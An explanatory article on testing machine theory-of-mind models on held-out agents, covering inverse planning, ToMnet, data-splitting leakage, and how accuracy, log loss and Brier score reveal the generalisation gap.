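# Testing mental-state models on agents they have not seen: the gap between seen and held-out agents

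## Models that infer what an agent wants and believes

A mental-state model is a computer model that takes a record of an agent's behaviour, infers what the agent wants and believes, and uses the inference to predict what the agent will do next. The agent can be a person, a robot or a simulated character on a grid. Psychologists call this ability in humans theory of mind, a term from a 1978 paper in which Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. Engineers want it in, for example, robots that work alongside people and software that has to anticipate other software. In most such uses, the model will have to predict agents whose behaviour was not in its training data, and it may not do this well even if it accurately predicts the agents it was trained on.

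A goal is what an agent wants on one occasion, while a preference is more stable across occasions. A preference can be described by a preference distribution, which gives the probability that the agent pursues each possible goal. Someone who eats at the Korean food truck four days in five and at the Lebanese truck on the fifth has a distribution of 0.8 and 0.2, though the goal on any given day is a single truck. A belief is something the agent takes to be true of its surroundings, rightly or wrongly. Attributing any of these to an agent means treating it as a cause of the agent's behaviour, but a record of that behaviour doesn't show any of them directly. For example, a student who walks past the Korean truck may dislike Korean food, or may expect something better round the corner.

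Beliefs are hard to test for because most of them are true. When an agent's beliefs match the facts, an observer who uses only the facts will make the same predictions as one who tracks the beliefs. Psychologists therefore use false beliefs. The best-known false-belief test is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted from an earlier puppet play by Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

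Every child in the study got the control questions right. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children, with a mean age of about four and a half, pointed to the basket in both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to where the marble really was in both trials. In the second trial the marble was in the experimenter's pocket, so a preference for the box can't explain their answers. They were using their own knowledge instead of Sally's.

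Younger typically developing children make the same mistake. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children up to about three years and five months score below chance on false-belief questions, while children of four and over score above it. An observer with no notion of belief does worse than chance when the agent is mistaken but well the rest of the time, so a good average over ordinary behaviour can hide the defect. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers have adapted the false-belief test to grid worlds, where the object an agent is heading for changes place and the model has to predict whether the agent goes to the old location or the new one.

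### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and a belief about where things are, and works out which actions make sense. Inverse planning infers, from the actions, the goals and beliefs that would make them sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this idea and compares its inferences with the judgements of people who watched a dot move through a small maze towards one of three marked goals.

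The calculation begins with a prior, the probability of each goal before the agent has moved. Next comes a rule for how an agent with a given goal would act. In the maze every step costs something until the agent arrives, so a sensible agent takes a short route. Real agents wander a little, and the rule allows for that by making the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then carrying on to the goal. The number β sets how strictly the agent plans. At zero it moves at random, and at high values it hardly ever leaves the shortest path. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the action probabilities:

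P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals gives probabilities that add up to one. To predict the next action, the model averages that action's probability under each goal, weighting each goal by its new probability.

For example, a student crosses an open lawn divided into squares, moving one square at a time north, south, east or west. A café lies three squares north and three west of the student's starting point, and a library three north and three east. The student usually goes to the café, so the prior is 0.8 for the café and 0.2 for the library. The total journey is two steps shorter after a step towards the goal than after a step away from it, so with β at about 0.69, each step towards the goal is four times as likely as each step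 away. The student goes north, then east twice. Whichever goal the student has, two of the four possible moves at every point on this walk lead towards it and two lead away, so each move towards it has probability 0.4 and each move away has probability 0.1.

| Observed step | Probability if heading for café | Probability if heading for library | Café, after the step | Library, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
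| (none yet) | – | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| North | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| East | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The step north is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change the odds. Each step east multiplies the odds of the library by four, so two of them raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.8. For the fourth step, the model predicts north with probability 0.40, east with 0.34 (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), west with 0.16 and south with 0.10. Before the walk began, the probabilities were 0.16 for east and 0.34 for west.

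The answer depends on the modeller's assumptions. With β at 1.1 instead of 0.69, the same three steps give the library a probability of 0.95. The answer also depends on which goals the model allows. A model that allows only one fixed goal per walk has to treat any detour as noise. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared that version with one in which agents can change goals on the way and one in which they can have a subgoal, such as dropping off a letter. The changing-goal version came closest to people's judgements in the first two experiments. The subgoal version came closest in the third, in which participants studied several paths and predicted the next one. Its best fit in that experiment correlated with their answers at 0.97.

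All of these models assumed that the agent knows the layout of the maze, so none could represent a false belief. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves an office and can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

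To reach that conclusion the model has to infer desires and beliefs together. For a single action the formula is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation)

Read from the right, it starts with a prior over what the agent wants, what it initially believes and the actual state of the world. It then covers what the agent can see from its position, how that changes the agent's belief, and how the agent acts on the changed belief.

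The lawn example shows why it matters to infer desires and beliefs together. Suppose the library has a coffee machine, and half the students have heard a false rumour that the café is shut. The student wants coffee with probability 0.8 and a book with probability 0.2. There are then three possible explanations: the student wants coffee and thinks the café is open (0.4), wants coffee and thinks it is shut (0.4), or wants a book (0.2). After the same three steps, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32. The most likely explanation is now that the student wants coffee and falsely believes the café is shut, but a model with no variable for beliefs would have attributed the walk to wanting a book. The second explanation stays twice as likely as the third because both lead to the library by the same route. Only other information about the student, such as where they went on earlier days, could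 distinguish between them.

Across 73 food-truck scenarios, the full model's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simplified version whose agents always believe the truth reached 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A rival model without mental states, which used ten fitted weights to turn features of the agent's motion into ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, participants inferred the locations of three unseen food carts from the path of someone looking for lunch. The motion model needed 48 newly fitted weights and reached 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. These results are decent evidence that the mental-state variables help explain human judgements in ways that motion cues do not. But they measure agreement with human observers, who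 could share the model's mistakes, and the agents were animations that the experimenters had drawn. The results do not show how well the model would predict a new agent's next move.

### Learning from many agents

Inverse planning requires someone to write down the possible goals, the costs, the effects of actions and the rule by which agents choose. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) left all of this to a neural network called ToMnet. Such a network is trained on several episodes from each of many agents, where an episode is one run from start to goal or time-out. For each training example, the program picks an agent and gives the network some of that agent's past episodes, called the context, often with the opening of a new episode. The network predicts what the agent does next, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Because the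 agent changes from one example to the next, learning a general method for turning a context into a prediction reduces the error more than memorising any single agent's habits, provided that the agents are many and varied.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the outcome in Bayesian terms. The trained weights act as a prior, since they hold what the training agents have in common. The network uses the context to compute an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises one particular agent, and this embedding acts as the posterior. For the student on the lawn, the context might be ten earlier walks, eight of them to the café. A well-trained network could start from something like the 0.8 in the table and shift towards the library as it observed the steps east. But nobody could say in advance which number inside it, if any, would stand for "wants coffee" or "thinks the café is shut".

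A learned model does not have to assume that agents plan well. If the training agents are clumsy or short-sighted in some regular way, the network can learn that pattern, whereas an inverse planner can only treat it as noise unless its designer anticipated it. But learned models can need a lot of data. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned the same way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

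### Structured models, unstructured models and the ground between

The two approaches lie near opposite ends of a range from structured to unstructured models. A structured model has separate, named variables for desires, beliefs or goals, and a stated rule or fixed route from them to action. Inverse planning is the clearest example. An unstructured model maps observed behaviour to predictions through learned features with no assigned meaning. To predict what an agent would do if it believed the café was shut, a user can set the belief in a structured model to "shut" and run the prediction again, which isn't possible in an unstructured model because it has no separate belief variable.

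Neural networks with supervised belief and desire outputs fall in between. During training, they receive the correct beliefs and desires as labels and learn to predict them along with the behaviour. The choice of variables often comes from the belief-desire-intention scheme, which Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and Rao and Georgeff (1995) turned into a design for software agents. In this scheme, an agent has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, and from these it forms an intention, a plan it commits to. In navigation tasks, the intention is the destination.

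Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a set of models that covers most of the range from least to most structured. Each model predicts where a simulated pedestrian is going. The least structured is a network that receives only the current path. The second also receives the pedestrian's past episodes. The third has the same inputs as the second and is also trained on belief and desire labels, but it forecasts the destination from the raw embeddings, so the forecast can ignore the predicted beliefs and desires. The fourth computes its forecast only from the predicted beliefs and desires and an embedding of the current path, so editing a belief changes the forecast's inputs. The most structured model is an inverse planner with no neural network. It takes its prior from how often the pedestrian has visited each place and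 assumes fairly direct routes.

Comparing each model in this series with the next separates features that people tend to group together as "structure". The third model adds labels to the second, and the fourth adds only the forced route to the third. Both steps rely on the simulator, which records what each pedestrian wants and believes because it uses them to generate the behaviour. Datasets of real people's movements contain no such labels.

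## Why agents must be held out, and what can be new about them

Researchers test a model on data that they kept out of its training, and the simplest way to choose those data is at random. But when they split episodes of behaviour at random, each agent usually has some episodes in the training set and others in the test set, so the test set contains no agents that are new to the model.

Suppose forty people work around a square with four cafés, A, B, C and D. Each person has a favourite, goes there on 80% of days and divides the other days equally among the remaining three. Each café is the favourite of ten people. A researcher records everyone's walk to lunch for a hundred days, trains a model on a random 80% of the walks and tests it on the rest. Ana, one of the forty, has about eighty walks in the training set. If the model can recognise her, perhaps by the door she comes out of, it can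 store her favourite café and predict her remaining walks with 80% accuracy. When Ben starts work in the square and comes out of an unfamiliar door, the same model has only a one in four chance of predicting his café, because it has memorised which café goes with each door instead of learning to infer preferences from what people do.

Removing names from the data doesn't prevent this, because behaviour alone can identify a person. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on some of each child's movement recordings identified the child in the remaining recordings with 100% accuracy.

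### The evidence from medical sensors

Medical researchers have measured how much this can distort a result. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) begins with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a classifier diagnoses about half of unseen people correctly. But if each person contributes ten records and the researcher splits the records at random between training and testing, the classifier has already seen that 0.4 metres per second goes with "healthy", so it can score 100% by recognising people.

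The researchers then ran the comparison on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. The classifier was trained to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data. When the researchers split the records at random, its error was about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. When they split by person, the error was 27% after training on one person and testing on another. It fell to 9% with fifteen people in each set, and to about 7% with 29 people in the training set and one in the test set. So the random split understated the error and hid the benefit of training on more people.

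The smartphone dataset resembles the cafés more closely than the Parkinson's example does, because everyone in it both walks and sits. Recognising a person therefore helps only by supplying examples of how that person walks and sits. In the Parkinson's example, each person's diagnosis is fixed, so recognising the person is enough to give the diagnosis.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 split their data by record. Among the papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person. The papers studied different conditions with different devices, so the split may not explain the whole gap in error.

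*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) gives more direct evidence that recognising people is enough for a high score. The study used recordings of electrical brain activity from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression, cut into two-second segments. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient's recording above a random healthy person's (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Splitting the data randomly by segment gave an AUC of 0.9996, and splitting it by person gave 0.939. The researchers then trained another classifier only to recognise people, without giving it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This gave an AUC of 1.000. Given the 0.939, the recordings do seem to contain real information about depression, but nobody could have learned that from the random split.

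Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate how far the argument holds in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little objects that people differ so much that removing one person's records can remove part of the pattern the model needs. A high error on new people might then reflect inadequate training data, and the low error from the random split might not come from recognizing individuals. Little adds that splitting by person leaves other shortcuts in place. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a classifier can use age to do well on people it has never seen.

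*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) tested the first objection by shuffling the diagnoses among people, giving all of one person's records the same shuffled label, and then splitting the records at random. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with disease, so any score above chance had to come from recognising people. With voice recordings from 22 people, the average AUC on shuffled labels was 0.95, and models trained on the true labels scored no higher. The effect weakened as the number of people grew. The researchers also found that models trained on too few people do badly on new ones, as Little had suggested, but this can't explain a high score on shuffled labels.

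Little's point about other shortcuts still applies to the cafés. If everyone in the north building prefers the café next to it, a model can predict a newcomer's choice from the building alone. Holding out agents prevents the model from looking up an individual, but it doesn't prove that the model has inferred anything about that individual's mind.

Varoquaux argues that a system's intended use should decide how the data are split. A system that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients, while one that will follow known patients should be tested on their later records. Saeb and colleagues agree, and add that a random split is wrong even for known patients, because it lets the model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones. Most mental-state models are meant for agents their designers have never recorded, so they should be tested on new agents.

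### What can be new

Even a later episode of a seen agent may contain little that is new. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) examined models that predict where a person or taxi will go next, training them on the first 70% of each user's trips and testing them on the last 20%. On test trips that closely matched a training trip, the model's top five guesses included the correct place at least 90% of the time. On trips with no counterpart in training, the figure was at most 5%, and a simple table of how often people go from one place to the next did better than the neural networks. Unusual trips are probably harder for any predictor, so memorisation may not account for the whole difference. But an average over all test trips would mostly reflect how many of them were repeats.

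A new episode for Ana may be the same walk on another day, or may start from a meeting across town. In either case, the model can use what it stored about her.

Ben is a new agent from the same population if his preferences come from the same distribution as the forty's. None of his walks are in the training data, but what the forty have in common still applies to him. Some new agents are a much harder test than others. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on 120 held-out neural-network agents with the same three designs and the same four possible favourite objects as the 120 training agents. The held-out agents differed in the random seed used to train them. A person who moves to the square from another country could differ from the forty in many more ways.

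A population can also have another preference distribution. The forty are regulars, but the staff of a neighbouring office might like variety. To see what this does to a model, suppose that each person's four café probabilities come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter α is small for a population of regulars and large for one whose members spread their visits. If someone has gone to café A on m of n days, the best prediction that they go there next is:

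P(next visit is to A) = (m + α) / (n + 4α)

After one visit to A, a model that has learned α = 0.01 from regulars predicts another with probability 0.97, while one that has learned α = 3 from people who like variety predicts it with probability 0.31. Each model's prediction is right for the population it learned from but would be badly wrong for the other. After ten days with eight visits to A, the predictions are 0.80 and 0.50, so the mistaken assumption matters less with more evidence. Rabinowitz and colleagues used these two values of α, among others, to generate agents that moved at random with fixed probabilities, and found that ToMnet predicted new agents best when they came from the population it was trained on.

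A belief pattern is new when no training agent held that set of beliefs. For example, some of the forty may have wrongly thought B was shut and others that C was shut, but nobody thought both were. If Ben thinks both are shut, he combines familiar beliefs in a new way. Predicting his walk is probably harder if he thinks D is shut, because no training agent avoided D for that reason. None of these beliefs affects his walk on days when he wants A, so a test needs enough days when they do.

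The way of deciding can be new too. The forty choose a café before they leave and walk straight to it. A newcomer with Ana's exact preferences and beliefs might instead circle the square and enter the first café with a free table. Passing A suggests that Ana wants something else, but the newcomer may have passed it only because it was full. In *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*, Persiani and Hellström argue that an observer generally can't know how an unfamiliar agent represents the world or chooses its actions, and that ToMnet would need training examples of every kind of agent it might meet. They instead extend inverse planning to infer not only the agent's beliefs and goals but also which of the observer's existing action models, or descriptions of the available actions, fits the agent best. Their experiments varied the beliefs and goals but kept the action models fixed, so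 they didn't test the inference of action models, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Finally, a seen agent's preferences can change. If Ana becomes a vegan and C replaces A as her favourite, a model that looks up her old habit will be right on one day in fifteen, which is worse than guessing. She isn't a held-out agent, so splitting by agent would miss this case. The researcher has to split her walks by date and report whether the model sees any walks from after the change.

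### Crossing new agents with new beliefs

A held-out agent with a held-out belief pattern is new in two respects. If a model's accuracy drops from 70% on familiar cases to 50% on such agents, the result doesn't show which novelty caused the drop. A two-by-two design tests every combination:

| | Belief pattern in training | Held-out belief pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Seen agent | Ana thinks B is shut | Ana thinks B and C are shut |
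| Held-out agent | Ben thinks B is shut | Ben thinks B and C are shut |

The two kinds of novelty can interact, so testing each separately and adding up the losses may not be enough. Suppose B is Ana's usual second choice and she hasn't been there for weeks. A model that has stored her habits can take this as a sign that she thinks B is shut. If Ben avoids B, the model has no stored habit for comparison, and he may simply dislike the place. The model might still succeed by relying on what other people did in the same situation, but only if the belief pattern is familiar. It could therefore do well in three cells and fail in the fourth, where both the agent and the belief pattern are new.

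Biologists use the same design for predictions about pairs. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that separates test pairs by whether both members, only the first, only the second or neither appeared in training. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) shows why this is useful. One of its tasks was to predict which drugs act on which proteins. Under random splits, a baseline that ignored the drug and used only how often the protein had appeared in positive pairs did about as well as advanced models. Such baselines fell close to chance on test sets in which each drug and protein had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. A café model could take a similar shortcut by learning that people who think B is shut usually go to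 A, without using any information about the particular person.

The design needs a lot of data. If a researcher holds out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the belief patterns, and every person occurs with every pattern, only 64% of the episodes remain for training and only 4% combine a new person with a new pattern. A simulator can generate more episodes of that kind, as Doering and colleagues do in their campus study, but a researcher with recordings of real people usually can't.

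### How much the model has seen of the new agent

"Held-out" means only that an agent's episodes were absent from training. The model may still receive some of them as context at prediction time, and how many it receives can matter more than the choice of model. With no information about Ben's past walks, the best possible prediction before he sets off is right 25% of the time. With one past walk, predicting the same café again is right 65% of the time. With ten, predicting his most frequent café is right just under 80% of the time. A reported accuracy of 65% on new people could therefore be the best achievable result or a poor one, depending on how many past walks the model was given.

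Rabinowitz and colleagues varied how much context ToMnet received, giving it one observed move from each of zero to ten past episodes. Even with no past episodes, its predictions were better than chance, because all the agents in that population behaved alike in some positions, such as when they could reach only one object. The predictions improved with more past episodes.

Besides the number of episodes, a study should report what they contain, how recent they are, and how much of the current walk the model sees. Ten complete walks reveal more than ten single moves, and walks from last week are more useful than walks from last year if preferences change. If Ben believed B was shut during all ten walks, they can't show how much he likes it. The model may also see part of the current walk, and the last few steps before a café door make the prediction easy. For example, Doering and colleagues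 give their context models ten past episodes and five recent ones from the same pedestrian, and report accuracy separately for different fractions of the current path.

The gap between seen and held-out agents also depends on context. If the model receives ten walks from each agent as context, it has still been trained on about eighty more of Ana's. Its advantage in predicting Ana over Ben should be largest with no context and shrink as the context grows. If the gap persists when the context is long, the model is probably using Ben's walks poorly. If the gap disappears, the model may still only be counting his visits, so researchers should compare it with a simple visit count given the same context.

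## How the gap is calculated and reported

The generalisation gap compares a model's score on new episodes of seen agents with its score on episodes of held-out agents. High accuracy is good but a high loss is bad, so the order of subtraction depends on the score. With the two definitions below, a positive gap always means that the model does worse on new agents:

accuracy gap = accuracy on seen agents − accuracy on held-out agents

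loss gap = loss on held-out agents − loss on seen agents

The gap can be hard to interpret because the held-out agents may be easier or harder to predict than the seen ones, and because most studies have too few agents to measure it precisely.

### Accuracy, log loss and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of episodes in which the agent pursues the goal to which the model assigned the highest probability. It does not depend on how high that probability was.

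Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, averaged over episodes. For a single episode, it is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It has no upper limit.

The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the goals:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to goal i, and yᵢ is 1 for the goal the agent pursued and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, when the model put all its probability on the right goal, to 2, when it put all of it on a single wrong one. A simpler version for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1, so researchers should state which version they use. In the summed version, a model with no information that spreads its probability evenly over N goals scores 1 − 1/N. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *HiVAE*, use this version on a campus map with 3,185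 possible destinations, where an even spread scores almost 1. Some of the networks they tested score above 1, which is worse than an even spread.

Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules. This means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Accuracy doesn't have this property, because many different forecasts share the same top choice.

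The table shows the difference with the expected scores of four forecasts for Ana, who goes to her favourite café on 80% of days.

| Probability for her favourite | Probability for each other café | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.067 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 80% | 1.84 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |

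The top three forecasts have the same accuracy, although the third is far too confident. That forecast is worse than an even spread by log loss, but by the Brier score it is much better than an even spread and only slightly worse than the forecast above it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so collecting more episodes wouldn't make the rankings match. A model that becomes overconfident about new agents could therefore have a large gap in log loss, a small one in Brier score and none in accuracy.

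The same asymmetry appears with milder errors. Suppose an agent turns left on 80% of days. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.8, so they have the same expected Brier score, but their expected log losses are 0.54 and 0.53. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) gives the general result that the log score favors the higher-entropy, or more spread-out, of two equally calibrated forecasts.

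Log loss also depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) points out. If Ana goes to A and two models both gave A a probability of 0.5, they have the same log loss. But if one model split the other 0.5 evenly among the remaining cafés and the other put it all on B, their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.50.

A few episodes can dominate an average log loss. Rabinowitz and colleagues had a similar problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Their estimates varied a lot when one set gave some outcome very little probability. Mixing a small uniform probability into every forecast would have helped, but the amount would have been arbitrary, so they used a more stable measure for part of their analysis. Researchers who add such a correction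 before calculating log loss should report its size, because it limits the penalty for a confident mistake and so affects the gap.

### When held-out agents are easier or harder to predict

Even a perfect model can't predict everything an agent does. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected value of a proper score is the sum of an entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, and a divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. For a model that predicts agents, the relevant comparison is with the best predictor that has the same information. Its score is the ceiling. In terms of loss, the ceiling is the lowest loss anyone could achieve, and whatever a model loses beyond that is its excess loss. The gap then has two parts:

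loss gap = (best possible loss on held-out agents − best possible loss on seen agents) + (excess loss on held-out agents − excess loss on seen agents)

The first part depends only on the agents, so it is the same for any model. Only the second part measures how well this model performs on new agents. The two parts can have opposite signs, so a model can seem to improve on held-out agents while getting much further from the ceiling.

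For example, suppose every agent chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities of its own. These probabilities come from the same kind of Dirichlet distribution as the café preferences, with the parameter now written as a. The model sees an agent act once and predicts its next action. With five options instead of four, the earlier formula gives:

P(the agent repeats the action) = (1 + a) / (1 + 5a)

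P(the agent takes a particular other action) = a / (1 + 5a)

With a = 3, the chance of a repeat is 4/16, or 0.25, and the chance of each other action is 0.1875. With a = 0.01, the chance of a repeat is 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, and the chance of each other action is about 0.0095.

Take a model that has learned a = 3 perfectly. It always gives the observed action a probability of 0.25 and the others 0.1875. The corresponding log losses are 1.386 when the agent repeats the action and 1.674 when it doesn't. On the population it was trained on, its expected log loss is:

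0.25 × 1.386 + 0.75 × 1.674 = 1.60

On agents from the a = 0.01 population, the forecasts are the same but repeats are far more common:

0.962 × 1.386 + 0.038 × 1.674 = 1.40

The loss gap is −0.20, so the model looks better on strangers than on the agents it was trained for. But the best predictor for the new population would give a repeat 0.962, with a log loss of 0.039, and each other action 0.0095, with a log loss of 4.654. Its expected loss is:

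0.962 × 0.039 + 0.038 × 4.654 = 0.21

The model's excess loss is therefore 1.18 on the new population and zero on its own. Its raw loss is still slightly lower on the new agents, despite badly mistaken forecasts, because those agents are so repetitive.

In the reverse case, a model that has learned a = 0.01 meets agents with a = 3. It expects a repeat with near certainty, and three times in four it is wrong:

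0.25 × 0.039 + 0.75 × 4.654 = 3.50

The best possible loss on the new agents is 1.60, so the excess is 1.90. The raw gap is larger, at 3.29, because the new agents are harder for any model to predict.

| Model learned | Tested on | Accuracy | Log loss | Best possible log loss | Excess log loss | Brier score | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | a = 3 | 25% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
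| a = 3 | a = 0.01 | 96% | 1.40 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| a = 0.01 | a = 0.01 | 96% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| a = 0.01 | a = 3 | 25% | 3.50 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.43 | 0.63 |

Accuracy does not reveal the mistake. Both models always give a repeat the highest probability, which is also the best guess in both populations, so both models achieve the highest possible accuracy in both. The excess Brier score does reveal the mistake, but it is 0.63 in both directions because squared differences don't depend on which forecast is the true one. Only log loss penalizes unjustified confidence more than unjustified caution.

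As in the café example, the ceiling depends on how much of an agent's behavior the model is given. With no observed action, the best possible log loss is 1.61 in both populations, since all five actions are equally likely. After one action, it is 1.60 for a = 3 and 0.21 for a = 0.01. A predictor given each agent's exact probabilities would get 1.48 and 0.06, but comparing a model with that predictor would count missing information as model error. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured ToMnet's error across populations as a divergence from the agents' true probabilities. This divergence isn't zero even for a perfect learner, but they also plotted the results of exact Bayesian inference for comparison.

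The ceiling for a seen agent depends on whether information from training counts as available. Without any context, a model that has learned Ana's walks in training can predict her with 80% accuracy, but Ben with only 25%. If the ceiling for Ana includes what the model could have learned about her in training, the model is at the ceiling for both people, and the 55-point gap measures how much that information improves accuracy. If the ceiling includes only the context, the model is 55 points above it for Ana. Either definition can be useful, but researchers have to state which one they use.

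### Estimating the ceiling

In the Dirichlet example, researchers can calculate the ceiling with a few lines of arithmetic. In a richer simulation, they can often only approximate it, by giving a predictor the rules that generate the behaviour. Doering and colleagues do this with their inverse planner. After half the path, the planner's accuracy was 34.8% on seen agents and 40.4% on new ones, which suggests that the new pedestrians were easier to predict. The planner gives only an approximate ceiling, though, and one of their networks slightly exceeded its accuracy on seen agents at that point.

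With recordings of real people, nobody knows the true probabilities. One option is to train a second copy of the model on other people from the new population and test it on the same held-out people. If the second copy does much better, the first model's errors are not only due to these people being unpredictable. The second copy's score is a lower limit on the ceiling, and this method requires enough people from the new population to train on.

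Another option needs no extra training. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition from weather forecasting that splits the expected score into three terms:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the loss that would disappear if each forecast were replaced with the observed frequencies of the outcomes that follow it. Discrimination is how much those corrected forecasts reduce the loss compared with always forecasting the overall frequencies. Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the overall frequencies.

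For the model that learned a = 3 and was tested on a = 0.01, the terms are 1.18, 1.39 and 1.61. The researcher can find the first term, miscalibration, without knowing a, by comparing how often agents repeated the action (96%) with how often the model had predicted they would (25%). Here miscalibration equals the excess loss, because the observed action can be worked out from the model's forecast, and that action is all the best predictor would use from the context. A model that failed to use part of the context would also have excess loss that this term doesn't include.

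The uncertainty term is a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose. It is 1.61 in both populations because all five actions are equally common overall, but the populations differ in how predictable each individual is once the model has seen it act.

### Why the sample size is the number of agents

If a held-out set has 480 episodes from 15 agents, the study has sampled only 15 new agents, and some of them may be unusually easy or hard to predict. Researchers would learn little about the next agent from 30 more episodes of a predictable one.

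Statisticians describe this with a within-agent correlation, ρ. For a score that is either right or wrong, ρ is the variance of accuracy between agents divided by the total variance, p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. At an average of 36%, a ρ of 0.1 means that the agents' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If each agent contributes m episodes, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor called the design effect:

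design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 32 episodes per agent and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.1 = 4.1, so 480 episodes provide about as much information as 117 independent ones.

Suppose a study has 15 seen and 15 held-out agents with 32 test episodes each, as in the campus study, and the model is right about 36% of the time on both sets. Treating the episodes as independent gives each accuracy a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 480), or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by √4.1 raises this to 4.4. The two sets contain different agents, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is 4.4 × √2, or 6.3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 12 points either way, compared with 6 if the episodes were treated as independent. A study of this size could easily miss a true gap of 8 points, and a measured gap of zero is compatible with the model being 10 points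 worse on new agents.

Recording more episodes of the same agents would hardly reduce the margin, which would be about 11 points even with unlimited episodes. Spreading the same 480 episodes over 60 agents in each set would reduce it to about 8 points. At 32 episodes per agent, a margin of 5 points would require about 90 agents in each set. These figures assume that ρ is 0.1. A researcher should estimate ρ from the data, but with only 15 agents the estimate will be rough.

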